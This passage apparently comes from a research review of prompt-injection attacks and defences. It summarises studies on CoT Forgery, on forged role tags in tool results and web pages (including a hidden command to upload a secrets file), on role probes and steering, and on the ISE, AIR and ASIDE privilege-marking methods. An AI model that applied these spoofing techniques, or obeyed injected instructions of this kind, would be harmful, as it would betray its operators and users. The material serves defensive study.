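Ye and colleagues then developed an attack called CoT Forgery, which adds a passage to a harmful request. The passage imitates the style of the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. Forgeries with absurd arguments, such as allowing drug synthesis because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

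When another language model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose without changing their argument, their average success rate across six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the forged text fell from 79% to 29%. Replacing only the phrase "The user", which gpt-oss-20b often uses when it reasons, cut the success rate on that model from 61% to 42%.

The researchers also tested instructions hidden in web pages, which involve a different boundary from forged reasoning in a user's message. They wrapped one fixed command, to upload a file of secrets, in 212 ways. Some wrappers labelled the text as coming from the user, and others copied message headers from other models' chat formats. The researchers hid the wrapped commands in Wikipedia pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the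 command had the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

User-like wrappers might simply be better attacks, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the role each wrapper declared. Userness still predicted success. They estimated that a command with 10 points more Userness had about 1.8 times the odds of succeeding.

Even so, a correlation of this kind can't show that the role representation causes the attack to succeed. A wrapper that resembles a chat message might raise Userness and, separately, make the command stand out from the page around it. The rewritten forgeries are stronger evidence, because Ye and colleagues changed the style themselves and the attack's success rate fell sharply. This shows that style matters, but a rewrite changes everything the model computes from the text, including the role representation. They did not run a direct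 test, which would change the role representation without changing the text and check whether the model still obeys the command.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared role probes with other internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They scored 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 clean ones, and measured how often a random attack scored above a random clean prompt, where guessing would give 0.5. An adapted role probe reached 0.82 and 0.80 on attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 on attacks that failed, so role confusion is associated with success here too. But a measure of how far attention had moved away from the user's task reached 0.95 and 0.89 on the successful attacks. If role confusion were the whole mechanism, one might expect the role probe to do better. The comparison isn't quite fair to role probes, though, because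 the trusted task and the outside text shared one user message, with no tag between them.

### How much the tag tokens themselves matter

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that tags can matter a great deal, although the tomato conversation might suggest that models hardly use them.

An attacker who controls a product page can type a role tag into it. The operator's tokenizer may convert the tag into the single reserved token that marks a real message boundary, or into several ordinary tokens that spell out the same text. Zhan and colleagues compared the two using a forged block that closes the tool's message and opens a system message containing the attacker's instruction. Spelling out a tag takes more tokens, so they split ordinary words elsewhere in the reserved version to keep the token counts equal. The table shows how often four models called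 a harmful tool that the attacker named.

| Model | Forged tags as reserved tokens | Forged tags as ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

On three of the four models, most of the attack's effect came from the reserved tokens. Qwen3-8B mostly inferred the forged role from the spelling, which required reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the gap between the two encodings grew from 8 points to 50.

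Zhan and colleagues also changed Llama-3.1-8B's internal state directly, keeping the prompt fixed and replacing only the embedding at each forged tag. Using the embedding of the nearest ordinary token restored the attack to 98.4%, while using the average embedding of the pieces that spell the tag gave only 58.4%. So a single vector at the boundary can determine whether the model treats what follows as a new instruction.

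This is compatible with the role-probe results. In the tomato conversation, genuine tags surrounded text whose style pointed to another role, while in the forged block the tags and the text both pointed to a new system message. A tag can give text authority and still fail to take authority away from text that sounds authoritative. The harness should block an attacker's reserved tokens, because they are identical to the ones it uses to open a real message and the model has little basis for telling them apart.

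Spelling out forged tags as ordinary tokens is an easy but incomplete defence. A widely used tokenizer option does this only for tokens that a model's configuration declares special. In 33 of the 67 configurations that Zhan and colleagues examined, the option missed the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. An attacker can also search for ordinary tokens with embeddings close to those of the reserved ones. With the defence on, this search raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 92.2%, compared with 98.0% with no defence. The gap between reserved and ordinary tokens also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks, at 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B.

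Imitation role tags can fool current commercial models even when the tags arrive as plain text. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing such tags in tool results, along with text that reads like a user's request. It compared how often models carried out AgentDojo's malicious office tasks when the request came from the user and when it came from a tool result. GPT-5.4 carried them out 49.8% of the time when the request came from the user and 47.8% when it came from a tool result. The rates were 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 had a larger gap, with rates of 34.8% and 22.0%. The attackers could insert any characters, including ones that some real tools would filter out.

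To see which cues mattered, Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a snippet. Some conversations had misleading content but no fake tags, and others had fake tags around random web text. Fake tags fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style therefore fits some models better than others. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind of cue at a time, which barely helped it resist the other. Hierarchy training could leave the same gap if its examples cover only one kind of cue.

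Edelman and colleagues also used role probes to detect spoofing. The harness tracks which tokens came from a tool, so it can flag a page if a probe classifies some of them as user text. Probes trained on whole conversations made of random tokens separated spoofed pages from clean ones almost perfectly. They can't detect an injection that works without imitating another role. Ye and colleagues suggest also using probes to check whether a defence has changed how a model represents roles.

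### Whether models represent the ranking

A model could represent who wrote each instruction without representing which instruction should win. *How Language Models Choose Sides* comes closest to testing this, using conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on its residual stream, read just before the answer began, predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy (averaged over the two outcomes). A baseline that used only which conflict it was, how each instruction was phrased and which side gave which instruction reached 80%, so the internal state accounts for the other 17 points.

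However, the probe detects whether the model is about to follow the system or the user, not which one it should follow. The researchers say they expected a high score, because a model that sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user must differ internally between the two cases. The result does not show that Llama-3.1-8B stores a rule that the system outranks the user.

There is behavioural evidence that a model can identify a conflict between instructions and still fail to follow the system prompt. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that said to answer only in English and a later user message that asked for French. As the number of exchanges between the two instructions grew from one to eight, the rate at which the model followed the system prompt fell from 61.7% to zero. When the researchers asked the model separately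 whether the instructions conflicted, it answered correctly nearly every time.

Steering did make Llama-3.1-8B obey the system prompt more often, raising the rate from 0.132 to 0.530. To build the vector $v$, the researchers behind *Choose Sides* trained a probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the four directions and scaled the result to length 1. They added it at layer 12 while the model wrote:

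$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

The best result came at $\alpha=7$. The researchers counted only coherent answers. Otherwise, repetition loops would have inflated the score in one of the weaker settings, where they made up 98.3% of the outputs.

They ran each conflict twice, swapping which option was the system's and which was the user's. For list style and the opening word, steering moved the model towards the system's option in both arrangements. For JSON against plain text and past against present tense, the effect was large in one arrangement and almost absent in the other. On those two conflicts, the vector may have been pushing the model towards a particular format or tense rather than towards the system's option.

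Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, ran into a similar problem on the same model. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had found that models often defer more to social cues, such as a claim that most experts agree, than to the system role. Zeng tried to transfer that deference to the system role with a steering vector, computed as the model's average state on prompts that appealed to consensus minus its average state on conflicts between system and user.

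In one test, one role asked for fewer than five words and the other for more than thirty. Stronger steering made the answer shorter whichever role had asked for the short one. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role. If Zeng had tested only the arrangement in which the system asked for the short answer, the vector would have seemed to restore the system's authority. The evidence for Zeng's conclusion is thin because it comes from case studies like this one, which used a single question about the capital of China. A random vector also shortened the answers in one of the two arrangements.

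### Why a readable signal may not give control

A probe is trained to find the features that best predict the outcome. To change the outcome, a defender has to change the features that the model's later layers use, which may be different.

Take an invented model state with two coordinates, A and B. When the system is about to win, A is higher by 0.1 on average and B is higher by 2. A hardly varies otherwise (its variance is 0.001), while B is noisy (its variance is 1). Suppose that later layers take the decision from B and use A for some other purpose. One standard way to fit a probe weights the difference between the averages by the inverse of the covariance $\Sigma$:

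$$\theta=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\mathrm{system}}-\mu_{\mathrm{user}})$$

With no correlation between A and B, this gives $(0.1/0.001,\;2/1)=(100,\,2)$. The probe depends almost entirely on A, which is right for prediction because the gap in A is 3.2 standard deviations and the gap in B is only 2. Steering with a vector of length 7 in this direction moves A by about 7, which is 70 times its usual gap, but moves B by only 0.14. The decision barely changes, and A ends up at a value the model has never processed.

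In *Choose Sides*, the direction from this formula separated the outcomes best, but steering with it raised obedience to the system prompt only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Probes fitted in three different ways all predicted the winner well, yet their directions were nearly perpendicular. The vector that worked was the average of four probes. At $\alpha=5$ it raised obedience to 0.395, while none of the four raised it above 0.26 alone. Averaging may have cancelled what was specific to each conflict, though the study did not test this.

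Depth in the network matters as well. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, trained probes to tell whether a user message presented a command as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. The probes still worked when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks, scoring 0.92 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then took $d$, the direction of length 1 between the average states for requests and for notes, and swapped only that component between two prompts:

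$$h'=h+d\,d^{\top}(h^{D}-h)$$

Here $h$ is the state of a prompt that needs a calculator, and $h^{D}$ is the state of one that needs a weather tool. In Qwen2.5-7B, the swap never changed the model's choice of tool at the tested layers from 8 to 16, even though the role was already readable there. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time. Both prompts were genuine requests with the same role but needed different tools, so the "role" direction at these later layers must also carry information about which action comes next.

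The same kind of direction did little to reduce attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the injections arrive in tool results. Editing Qwen2.5-7B's state along the role direction left the attack success rate near its starting value of 34.6%. Using a direction computed from runs in which the model had obeyed or resisted injections in those tasks lowered the rate to 21.2%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Directions that worked in one setting also did little in others. For example, one learned from synthetic tool outputs had almost no effect on the Slack attacks.

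A signal that a probe can read can sometimes be used to control the model. *Choose Sides* is a partial example, and *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports another. In the latter, probes could detect whether a model was carrying out the original task or the injected one, and a steering vector derived from that signal significantly reduced successful injections. Such gains may not hold against an attacker who adapts. When Yu and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it.

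## Adding a privilege vector to each token: ISE and AIR

When Wallace and colleagues described OpenAI's hierarchy training in 2024, they suggested giving each level of the hierarchy its own embeddings. Later that year, Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024). Their method, ISE, adds a learned vector to every token's embedding to mark where the token came from.

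Role tags appear only at the start and end of a message, so Wu and colleagues expected their signal to weaken over a long text, such as a novel the model has to summarise. They also worried that attackers could copy the tags. ISE adds a privilege vector to every token of the product page.

### One vector for each source

The harness gives token $m$ a privilege label $h_m$ as well as its token number $x_m$. The label is 0 for system instructions, 1 for the user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The model looks up a vector for each number and adds the two:

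$$e_m=E^{\mathrm{tok}}[x_m]+E^{\mathrm{seg}}[h_m]$$

In the shop example, the word "discount" now enters the model with one vector if it comes from the system prompt and a different one if it comes from the product page. The two vectors differ by $E^{\mathrm{seg}}[0]-E^{\mathrm{seg}}[2]$ for every word, so later layers can detect the label along the same direction whatever the text is about.

The idea comes from BERT, an earlier Google language model that used such vectors to distinguish two passages in its input. With four levels and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B, ISE's table holds only 16,384 numbers. The researchers trained it together with all of the model's weights.

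They did this in two settings. In the first, they trained Llama-2-13B on about 52,000 short tasks from the Alpaca dataset, some of which include data to work on. The tasks all share one system prompt, so the researchers gave system and user text the same label. As a result, the models can only learn to separate trusted instructions from data. The training set has a clean version and a version in which half of the examples with data also contain a stray instruction, which the correct answer ignores.

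In the second setting, they trained Llama-3-8B on 200,000 UltraChat conversations and used GPT-4o to split 10,000 of the prompts into system instructions, user instructions and data. A second version of this training set adds 10,000 examples with specific system prompts. A third also adds a few thousand injections and attempts to extract the system prompt. In both settings, they also trained a comparison model without ISE on the same data.

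### How well ISE separates instructions from data

The main test used 208 tasks, each with data and a planted command to print "hacked". The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-13B over four static attacks. Both columns show results with reserved delimiter tokens.

| Training and place of the attack | Delimiters only | Delimiters and ISE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, end of the data | 49.4% | 33.7% |
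| Clean, start and end of the data | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial, end of the data | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, start and end of the data | 17.1% | 9.7% |

With clean training, ISE helped most against an attack that first fakes an answer to the user's task and then gives a new instruction. When this attack came at the end of the data, its ASR fell from 92.8% to 59.6%. Adversarial training nearly eliminated attacks at the end of the data, but helped much less when the same text also appeared at the start. The model seems to have learned partly to go by the attack's position, as Chen and colleagues found with SecAlign. ISE reduced this weakness but didn't remove it. Utility hardly changed. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its answers with a reference model's, moved by at most 1.5 points.

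Two further tests make it less clear that the label itself caused the improvement. Wu and colleagues ran 17 static attacks against the models with clean training. When reserved tokens separated the parts of the prompt, ISE lowered the average ASR from 75.2% to 49.0%. When ordinary text separated them, the ASR stayed at about 75% with or without ISE. If the label on each token were enough, the delimiters wouldn't matter so much. They recommend using ISE and reserved tokens together.

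They also gave the data the user's label at test time, as if the product page had come from the customer. For the Llama-3-8B model trained on the plain UltraChat set, ISE had lowered the ASR of a simple attack from 35.6% to 17.8%. With the wrong label, the ASR rose only to 23.6%, so about two thirds of the gain remained. The model trained with adversarial examples depended more on the label. Its ASR rose from 13.0% to 23.1%, which is worse than the 16.3% of its comparison model without ISE. The label therefore affects what the model obeys, but some of ISE's benefit must come from something else the model learned during training.

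### Protecting the system prompt from the user

In what Wu and colleagues call direct prompt injection, the user's own message contains the command to print "hacked". ISE lowered the average ASR on this test from 52.7% to 30.1% for the model trained on plain UltraChat. This isn't clearly an improvement, because the system prompt was general and a user who asks the model to print a word isn't breaking any of the operator's rules.

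Their prompt extraction test is closer to the shop's problem. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of two datasets as secret system prompts and tried to extract each one with 15 requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation so far. On one dataset, ISE raised the average share of failed extractions by at least 10 percentage points for all three training sets, including the one that already contained extraction attempts. On the other dataset, ISE raised it by over 20 points for the model trained on plain UltraChat.

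An extraction counted as successful only if it recovered at least 90% of the secret prompt. Wu and colleagues noticed that one ISE model had the best score partly because it followed instructions poorly and sometimes printed only part of the prompt. If that part contained the shop's discount code, the attack would still count as a failure.

ISE also helped somewhat against adaptive injections. When GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote an injection in the data to make it work, ISE lowered the ASR from 60.1% to 42.8% on the plain UltraChat model, and from 34.6% to 30.3% on the model trained against attacks. Against adaptive jailbreaks, where a user optimises a harmful request, the models gave safe responses at most 4% of the time, with or without ISE. The researchers had not expected ISE to help there, since the training data included no jailbreaks.

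### What other researchers found when they used ISE

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) retested ISE on Llama-3.1-8B and found a larger loss of response quality. With adversarial training, adding ISE to reserved delimiters lowered the average ASR of four static attacks from 15.4% to 3.1%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 83.3% to 79.2%. With clean training, the win rate fell by 5.6 points. Ma and colleagues suspect that shifting every token of a span by the same vector disturbs the meanings the model has already learned. Their own method, in which the added vector also depends on the content, avoided most of the drop in win rate. Unlike Wu's team, they found that ISE also helped without reserved delimiters, lowering the ASR from 46.5% to 36.7% after clean training.

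They also tested ISE on long dialogues in which a model calls several tools. In these tests, the attacker puts text in a tool result saying that the user's task is finished, followed by a new instruction. After training without attack examples, the attack succeeded 57.5% of the time with ISE and 56.7% with delimiters alone. Adversarial training brought both rates below 5%. So the gain that ISE gives on short tasks without attack examples did not carry over to long dialogues with tools, the setting that most resembles a working assistant.

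A model can also achieve a low ASR by ignoring content it should process. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with tasks in which a model can execute a planted question, process it as data or ignore it, each with a different output. For example, a model asked to list the universities in a text might find a question about which state Stanford is in. It executes the question if it answers "California", processes it if it adds Stanford to the list, and ignores it if it leaves Stanford out. On average, ISE made models execute the question 24.0 percentage points less often but ignore it 8.9 points more often. A shop using such a model to translate its reviews would lose some sentences.

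ISE is still used as a component. In 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* combined it with reserved delimiters, and *ASIDE* retested it alongside its own method, which rotates embeddings.

### Adding the label again at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh, of the chip company NVIDIA, suspected in 2025 that a label which enters only at the input fades as it passes through the network. Their method, Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR), adds a new label vector at every layer. If $x$ is the residual stream vector that enters layer $j$ for a token with privilege level $k$, the layer receives

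$$x'=x+S_j[k]$$

where $S_j$ is a table of learned vectors that belongs to that layer alone. ISE in effect has only the first table. For Llama-3.1-8B, AIR uses 33 tables with three levels each, which gives

$$33\times 3\times 4{,}096=405{,}504$$

new numbers, or about 0.005% of the model's eight billion. As with ISE, the model has to be trained together with its labels, whereas *Semantic Overlays* (2026) leaves the model frozen.

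A label can fade even if no later layer cancels it, because each layer rescales the whole residual stream to a standard size before using it. If the rest of the stream grows, the label's share shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label has length 1 and the rest of the stream has length 10 near the input and 100 near the output. After rescaling, the label makes up about a tenth of an early layer's input and about a hundredth of a late layer's. The late layer could learn to amplify the label's direction, so the information is still there, but it is harder to use.

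One result from the AIR experiments fits this account. Starting the label vectors as small random numbers worked for the Llama models but not for Qwen-2.5-7B. Kariyappa and Suh attributed this to Qwen's much larger internal vectors, and making the starting values five times as large improved the defence. They used the same larger values for ISE on Qwen to keep the comparison fair.

Researchers have had the same worry about word order. Attention alone doesn't register the order of tokens, so the original transformer adds a position vector to each embedding at the input. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that this information might get lost in the upper layers, and that later models benefited from adding it at each layer. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) learned separate position vectors for each layer of a 64-layer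 network. Llama models now encode position inside the attention blocks instead of at the input.

The precedent makes AIR plausible but gives little reason to expect a large effect. When Al-Rfou and colleagues added the position signal only at the input, their model's prediction error rose from 1.062 to 1.069 bits per character. They also replaced learned vectors with fixed ones in that test, so even this small difference may not be due to where the signal was added.

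### Delimiters, ISE and AIR under the same training

Kariyappa and Suh compared three ways of marking privilege: delimiters, ISE and AIR. They combined each with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, on three base models. They trained first on the ordinary Alpaca tasks and then on a version in which the data ends with an instruction from another task.

The test again used 208 tasks with a planted command to print "hacked". The static attacks were four simple wordings, two of which the models had seen in training. The gradient attack used a version of GCG and the defended model's weights to optimise 100 tokens in front of the command. Each cell below gives the ASR of the most successful static attack, followed by that of the gradient attack.

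| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 1.0% / 38.0% | 0.5% / 48.1% | 0.5% / 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 0% / 29.1% | 0% / 46.6% | 0% / 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 1.0% / 88.0% | 0.5% / 36.6% | 0.5% / 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 0.5% / 32.0% | 0% / 7.7% | 0% / 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.5% / 77.0% | 0% / 19.9% | 0% / 11.3% |
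| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 0% / 13.0% | 0% / 4.0% | 0% / 2.8% |

The static attacks are not useful for comparing the methods, because they rarely succeeded even without a defence. On the undefended models, which were trained only on the ordinary tasks, the most successful static attack worked 3.8% of the time. The gradient attack worked 77.5% of the time on the undefended 3B model and 99.5% of the time on the other two.

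Under the gradient attack, AIR had the lowest ASR in all six rows of the table. Kariyappa and Suh report that its ASR was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than that of the next best method. The gap is largest on the 3B model with supervised training. It is smallest on Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, where ISE already did well and the ratio in the table is 1.4, slightly below the reported range.

They see results improving from delimiters to ISE to AIR as the label reaches more of the model. The two larger models fit this pattern, but ISE did worse than delimiters on the 3B model under both kinds of training. AIR's advantage over ISE is therefore better supported than ISE's advantage over delimiters.

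Each row holds the model, training data and training method fixed, so the differences within it come from how the label enters. Supervised training and DPO can't be compared as directly, because the attack ran for 50 steps against the supervised models and 200 against the DPO models. The benefit of DPO may therefore be larger than it appears, and we can't tell from the table whether a better label helps more than better training. On Llama-3.1-8B, switching from delimiters to AIR under supervised training lowered the ASR from 77.0% to 11.3%. Keeping delimiters but switching to DPO lowered it to 13.0%, though against the longer attack. Combining AIR with DPO gave the lowest ASR.

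AIR mostly preserved utility. Its win rates on the Alpaca tasks were close to those of models without adversarial training, except for a 4.2% drop on Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training. On the SEP test, the AIR models trained with DPO had the best scores for both separation and utility. With supervised training, AIR still separated instructions from data best, but on some models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it carried out fewer legitimate probes than a model without adversarial training.

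These experiments are far removed from a working assistant. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, every task is a single short exchange, and the attacker always tries to elicit the same word. A real attacker might want a discount code or a call to a payment tool, and might plant the request in the fifth of ten tool results. ISE didn't help in the long tool dialogues of Ma and colleagues when training included no attacks, which is one reason to be cautious about AIR in that setting. The experiments also test only the boundary between trusted instructions and data, so they don't show whether AIR would keep a customer from overriding the system prompt.

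The gradient attack had the advantage of using the model's weights, but it ran for far fewer than GCG's usual 500 steps, and the attacker's loss against AIR fell as the search went on. The tests also left out attacks on the model's attention, such as ASTRA, and the genetic search that broke Meta-SecAlign. Kariyappa and Suh say that AIR offers no formal guarantee and that more advanced attacks might succeed.

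### Whether fading explains the gain

AIR could outperform ISE even if ISE's label does not fade in later layers. AIR trains 33 times as many label vectors, and because each layer's vector adds to the residual stream, the total label can grow much larger than ISE's single vector at the input. Each layer also gets a label suited to that layer's computation. Comparing AIR with one much larger vector at the input, or with the same vector repeated at every layer, would help separate these explanations. Using a probe to measure how readable ISE's label is at each layer would also help.

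Later evidence comes from Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*. They too argue that rescaling dilutes a label at the input, although they worry mainly about token embeddings growing during fine-tuning. Their model multiplies the label vector by a learned factor $\alpha$, which training can increase to compensate. It also adds a number to the attention score whenever a token from source $r_i$ looks at one from source $r_j$:

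$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The table $B$ is the same in every layer and head. It starts with a large negative number wherever user or assistant tokens attend to untrusted tokens, which makes that attention very weak. The source label thus acts at every layer, as in AIR, but on attention instead of the residual stream.

With the full method, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on all four models and all four test sets. When Zhang and colleagues set $B$ to zero and kept the label at the input, the success rates rose to between 8% and 98%. They conclude that suppression needs an explicit gate in the attention and can't rely on the embedding signal alone.

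The test does not show that a label at the input is useless, because the researchers removed $B$ only after training, from a model that had learned to depend on it. On the SEP test set, Llama-3-8B without $B$ had an ASR of 72.0%, more than twice the 32.5% of the original model with no defence. The same model trained on the same attack examples with no labels or attention changes had an ASR of 0.8%. Training can therefore produce resistance on this test without any gate, and a model trained with only the input label might have become resistant too.

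The low rates with the full design also depend on very precise labels. In the training examples and the matching SEP test, Zhang and colleagues marked only the planted instruction as untrusted and gave the surrounding passage the same label as the user's text. The shop's harness can identify the product page as outside text, but not which sentence a stranger added. It would have to mark the whole page as untrusted, and the assistant could then read very little of what the page says about induction hobs.

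## Rotating the embeddings of data: ASIDE

ISE and AIR mark a token by adding a learned vector to it. ASIDE, developed by some of the researchers behind the SEP score, instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves the embeddings of instructions alone. It has only two labels, so it suits the boundary between trusted instructions and data. *ASIDE* mentions that further rotations could represent a hierarchy with more levels, but does not test this.

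### How the rotation works

The software divides each embedding into pairs of numbers. In each pair, it swaps the two numbers and reverses the sign of the one that now comes first:

$$(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)\mapsto(-x_2,x_1,-x_4,x_3,\dots)$$

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Both have length $\sqrt{10}$, and they are at a right angle because $3\times(-1)+1\times 3=0$. Every other pair also keeps its length and turns by a right angle, so the whole embedding keeps its length and is at a right angle to the original. Rotating two embeddings in the same way also preserves their similarity, so "kettle" and "hob" are exactly as similar on the shop's product page as they would be in the system prompt.

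ISE shifts the embedding of every data token by the same vector, whose length is learned in training. ASIDE instead shifts each data token's embedding in a different direction, always by about 1.4 times the embedding's length.

The rotation is fixed during training, so ASIDE adds no parameters. Using a separate embedding table for data instead would double the number of embedding parameters and require a lot of training text with every token's role marked. The early workshop version of *ASIDE* gave data separate embeddings, which started as a rotated copy of the ordinary ones, but the version published in 2026 does not have these extra parameters.

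The model still needs fine-tuning. A pretrained model has never processed a rotated embedding, so its layers can't recognise the rotated vector for "kettle" as that word. Fine-tuning teaches the model to read rotated text. It also teaches the model to take its task from the unrotated text and treat the rotated text as material to work on, because the training examples use the two parts this way.

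An attacker who writes on the product page chooses the tokens, but the harness determines which of them the software rotates. To imitate an unrotated "reveal", the attacker would need a token whose embedding is that of "reveal" rotated the opposite way, and the vocabulary is unlikely to contain one. If the harness labels text strictly by source, the software also rotates any forged role tag on the page, so the tag no longer matches a real one. But the attacker may not need to undo the rotation, because the assistant has learned to read rotated text to answer questions about the page and can therefore read the planted instruction too.

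To check the choice of angle, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees. The SEP score peaked at 71.4% with a 90-degree rotation and fell on either side. This makes geometric sense because a small rotation leaves a word's embedding close to the original, while a 180-degree rotation only reverses every sign, which keeps the embedding on the same line.

### Results without attack examples

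The researchers trained six base models, which had no earlier instruction or safety training, on Alpaca tasks that contained no attacks. They trained three versions of each model, one with delimiters alone, one with ISE and one with ASIDE. All three versions used reserved tokens around the instructions and the data, and a system prompt that explained which was which. The table shows the SEP score and, in the last column, SEP utility.

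| Model | Delimiters | ISE | ASIDE | Utility, delimiters / ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% / 39.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% / 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 65.9% | 83.1% | 70.3% / 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% / 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% / 66.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 52.1% | 92.1% | 45.0% / 25.3% |

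ASIDE raised the score on all six models, by 44.1 percentage points on Mistral-7B and by 12.3 to 29.9 points on the others. The Mistral gain is the least convincing, because that model carried out only a quarter of the probes even when they were legitimate. The researchers attribute this low rate to a brittle utility test, and Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval did rise slightly. On every model, the AlpacaEval win rate stayed within 3 points of the delimiter version's.

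ASIDE also reduced the success of fixed attacks in data. For StruQ's four attacks with the "hacked" command, placed at the end of the data, the average ASR across the six models fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. On the text part of BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, web pages, tables and articles, the average fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

The StruQ results varied widely between models. The ASR fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama-2-7B and from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B had gained 30 points on SEP, so a model can get much better at leaving harmless stray questions unanswered while barely improving its resistance to these attacks. On that model, ASIDE helped against commands to ignore earlier instructions, but the simplest attack, a bare command with no trick, succeeded 36.1% of the time, up from 21.6%. When the attack text appeared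 at both the start and the end of the data, the average ASR across the six models fell only from 45.0% to 36.0%.

The researchers also ran four tests of direct attacks, in which a user tries to break a rule in the system prompt, and labelled the user's message as data. Gandalf is the test most like the shop's problem, since its system prompt contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR fell from 65.5% to 50.5% on Gandalf but rose from 66.0% to 78.4% on another test, RuLES. Labelling the customer's messages as data would be hard to use in the shop even if it worked better, because the assistant would have to follow requests in the same rotated form that it has learned to treat as material rather than as instructions.

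### Why ISE did worse than in its own paper

ISE barely differed from delimiters in these experiments. Averaged over the six models, its SEP score was 54.2%, compared with 54.1% for delimiters. Its average ASR on StruQ was 46.2% for attacks at the end of the data, slightly worse than delimiters, and 50.8% for attacks at both ends, nearly 6 points worse. ISE did improve ordinary answers, raising AlpacaEval win rates on all six models by 2.0 to 7.7 points, whereas Ma and colleagues had found that it lowered them.

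The retest is hard to reconcile with the original results from Wu and colleagues. Both teams trained Llama-2-13B on Alpaca tasks with reserved delimiters and used the same four attacks. ISE lowered the average ASR by about 16 points in the original experiment, but by only about 1 point in the retest, from 45.3% to 44.2%. The results differ most for the attack that fakes an answer to the user's task before giving a new instruction. Wu and colleagues found that ISE cut this attack's success rate by about a third, but in the retest it succeeded 98.6% of the time with or without ISE. ASIDE lowered that rate to 61.5%, close to ISE's result in the original experiment.

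The lack of attack examples in the retest can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues got their larger gain on this test from the training set without attacks. It may still be part of the explanation, since training a model to use a learned label might require such examples.

The two teams also used different Alpaca datasets, with answers from GPT-4 Turbo in the retest, and chose their learning rates differently. Wu and colleagues used a fixed rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The retest tried rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out ordinary tasks, where separating the two roles may bring little benefit. Under a low learning rate, ISE's vectors could have stayed too small to matter. Kariyappa and Suh had a similar problem on Qwen, where they had to start their label vectors at larger values. ASIDE avoids the problem because its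 rotation has its full size from the first training step. Measuring the length of the trained ISE vectors in both experiments would be an easy test of this explanation.

### What happens in the deeper layers

Kariyappa and Suh suspected that ISE's label fades in later layers. *ASIDE* partially tests this on Llama-3.1-8B by training a linear classifier at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using examples in which the words alone don't reveal a token's role.

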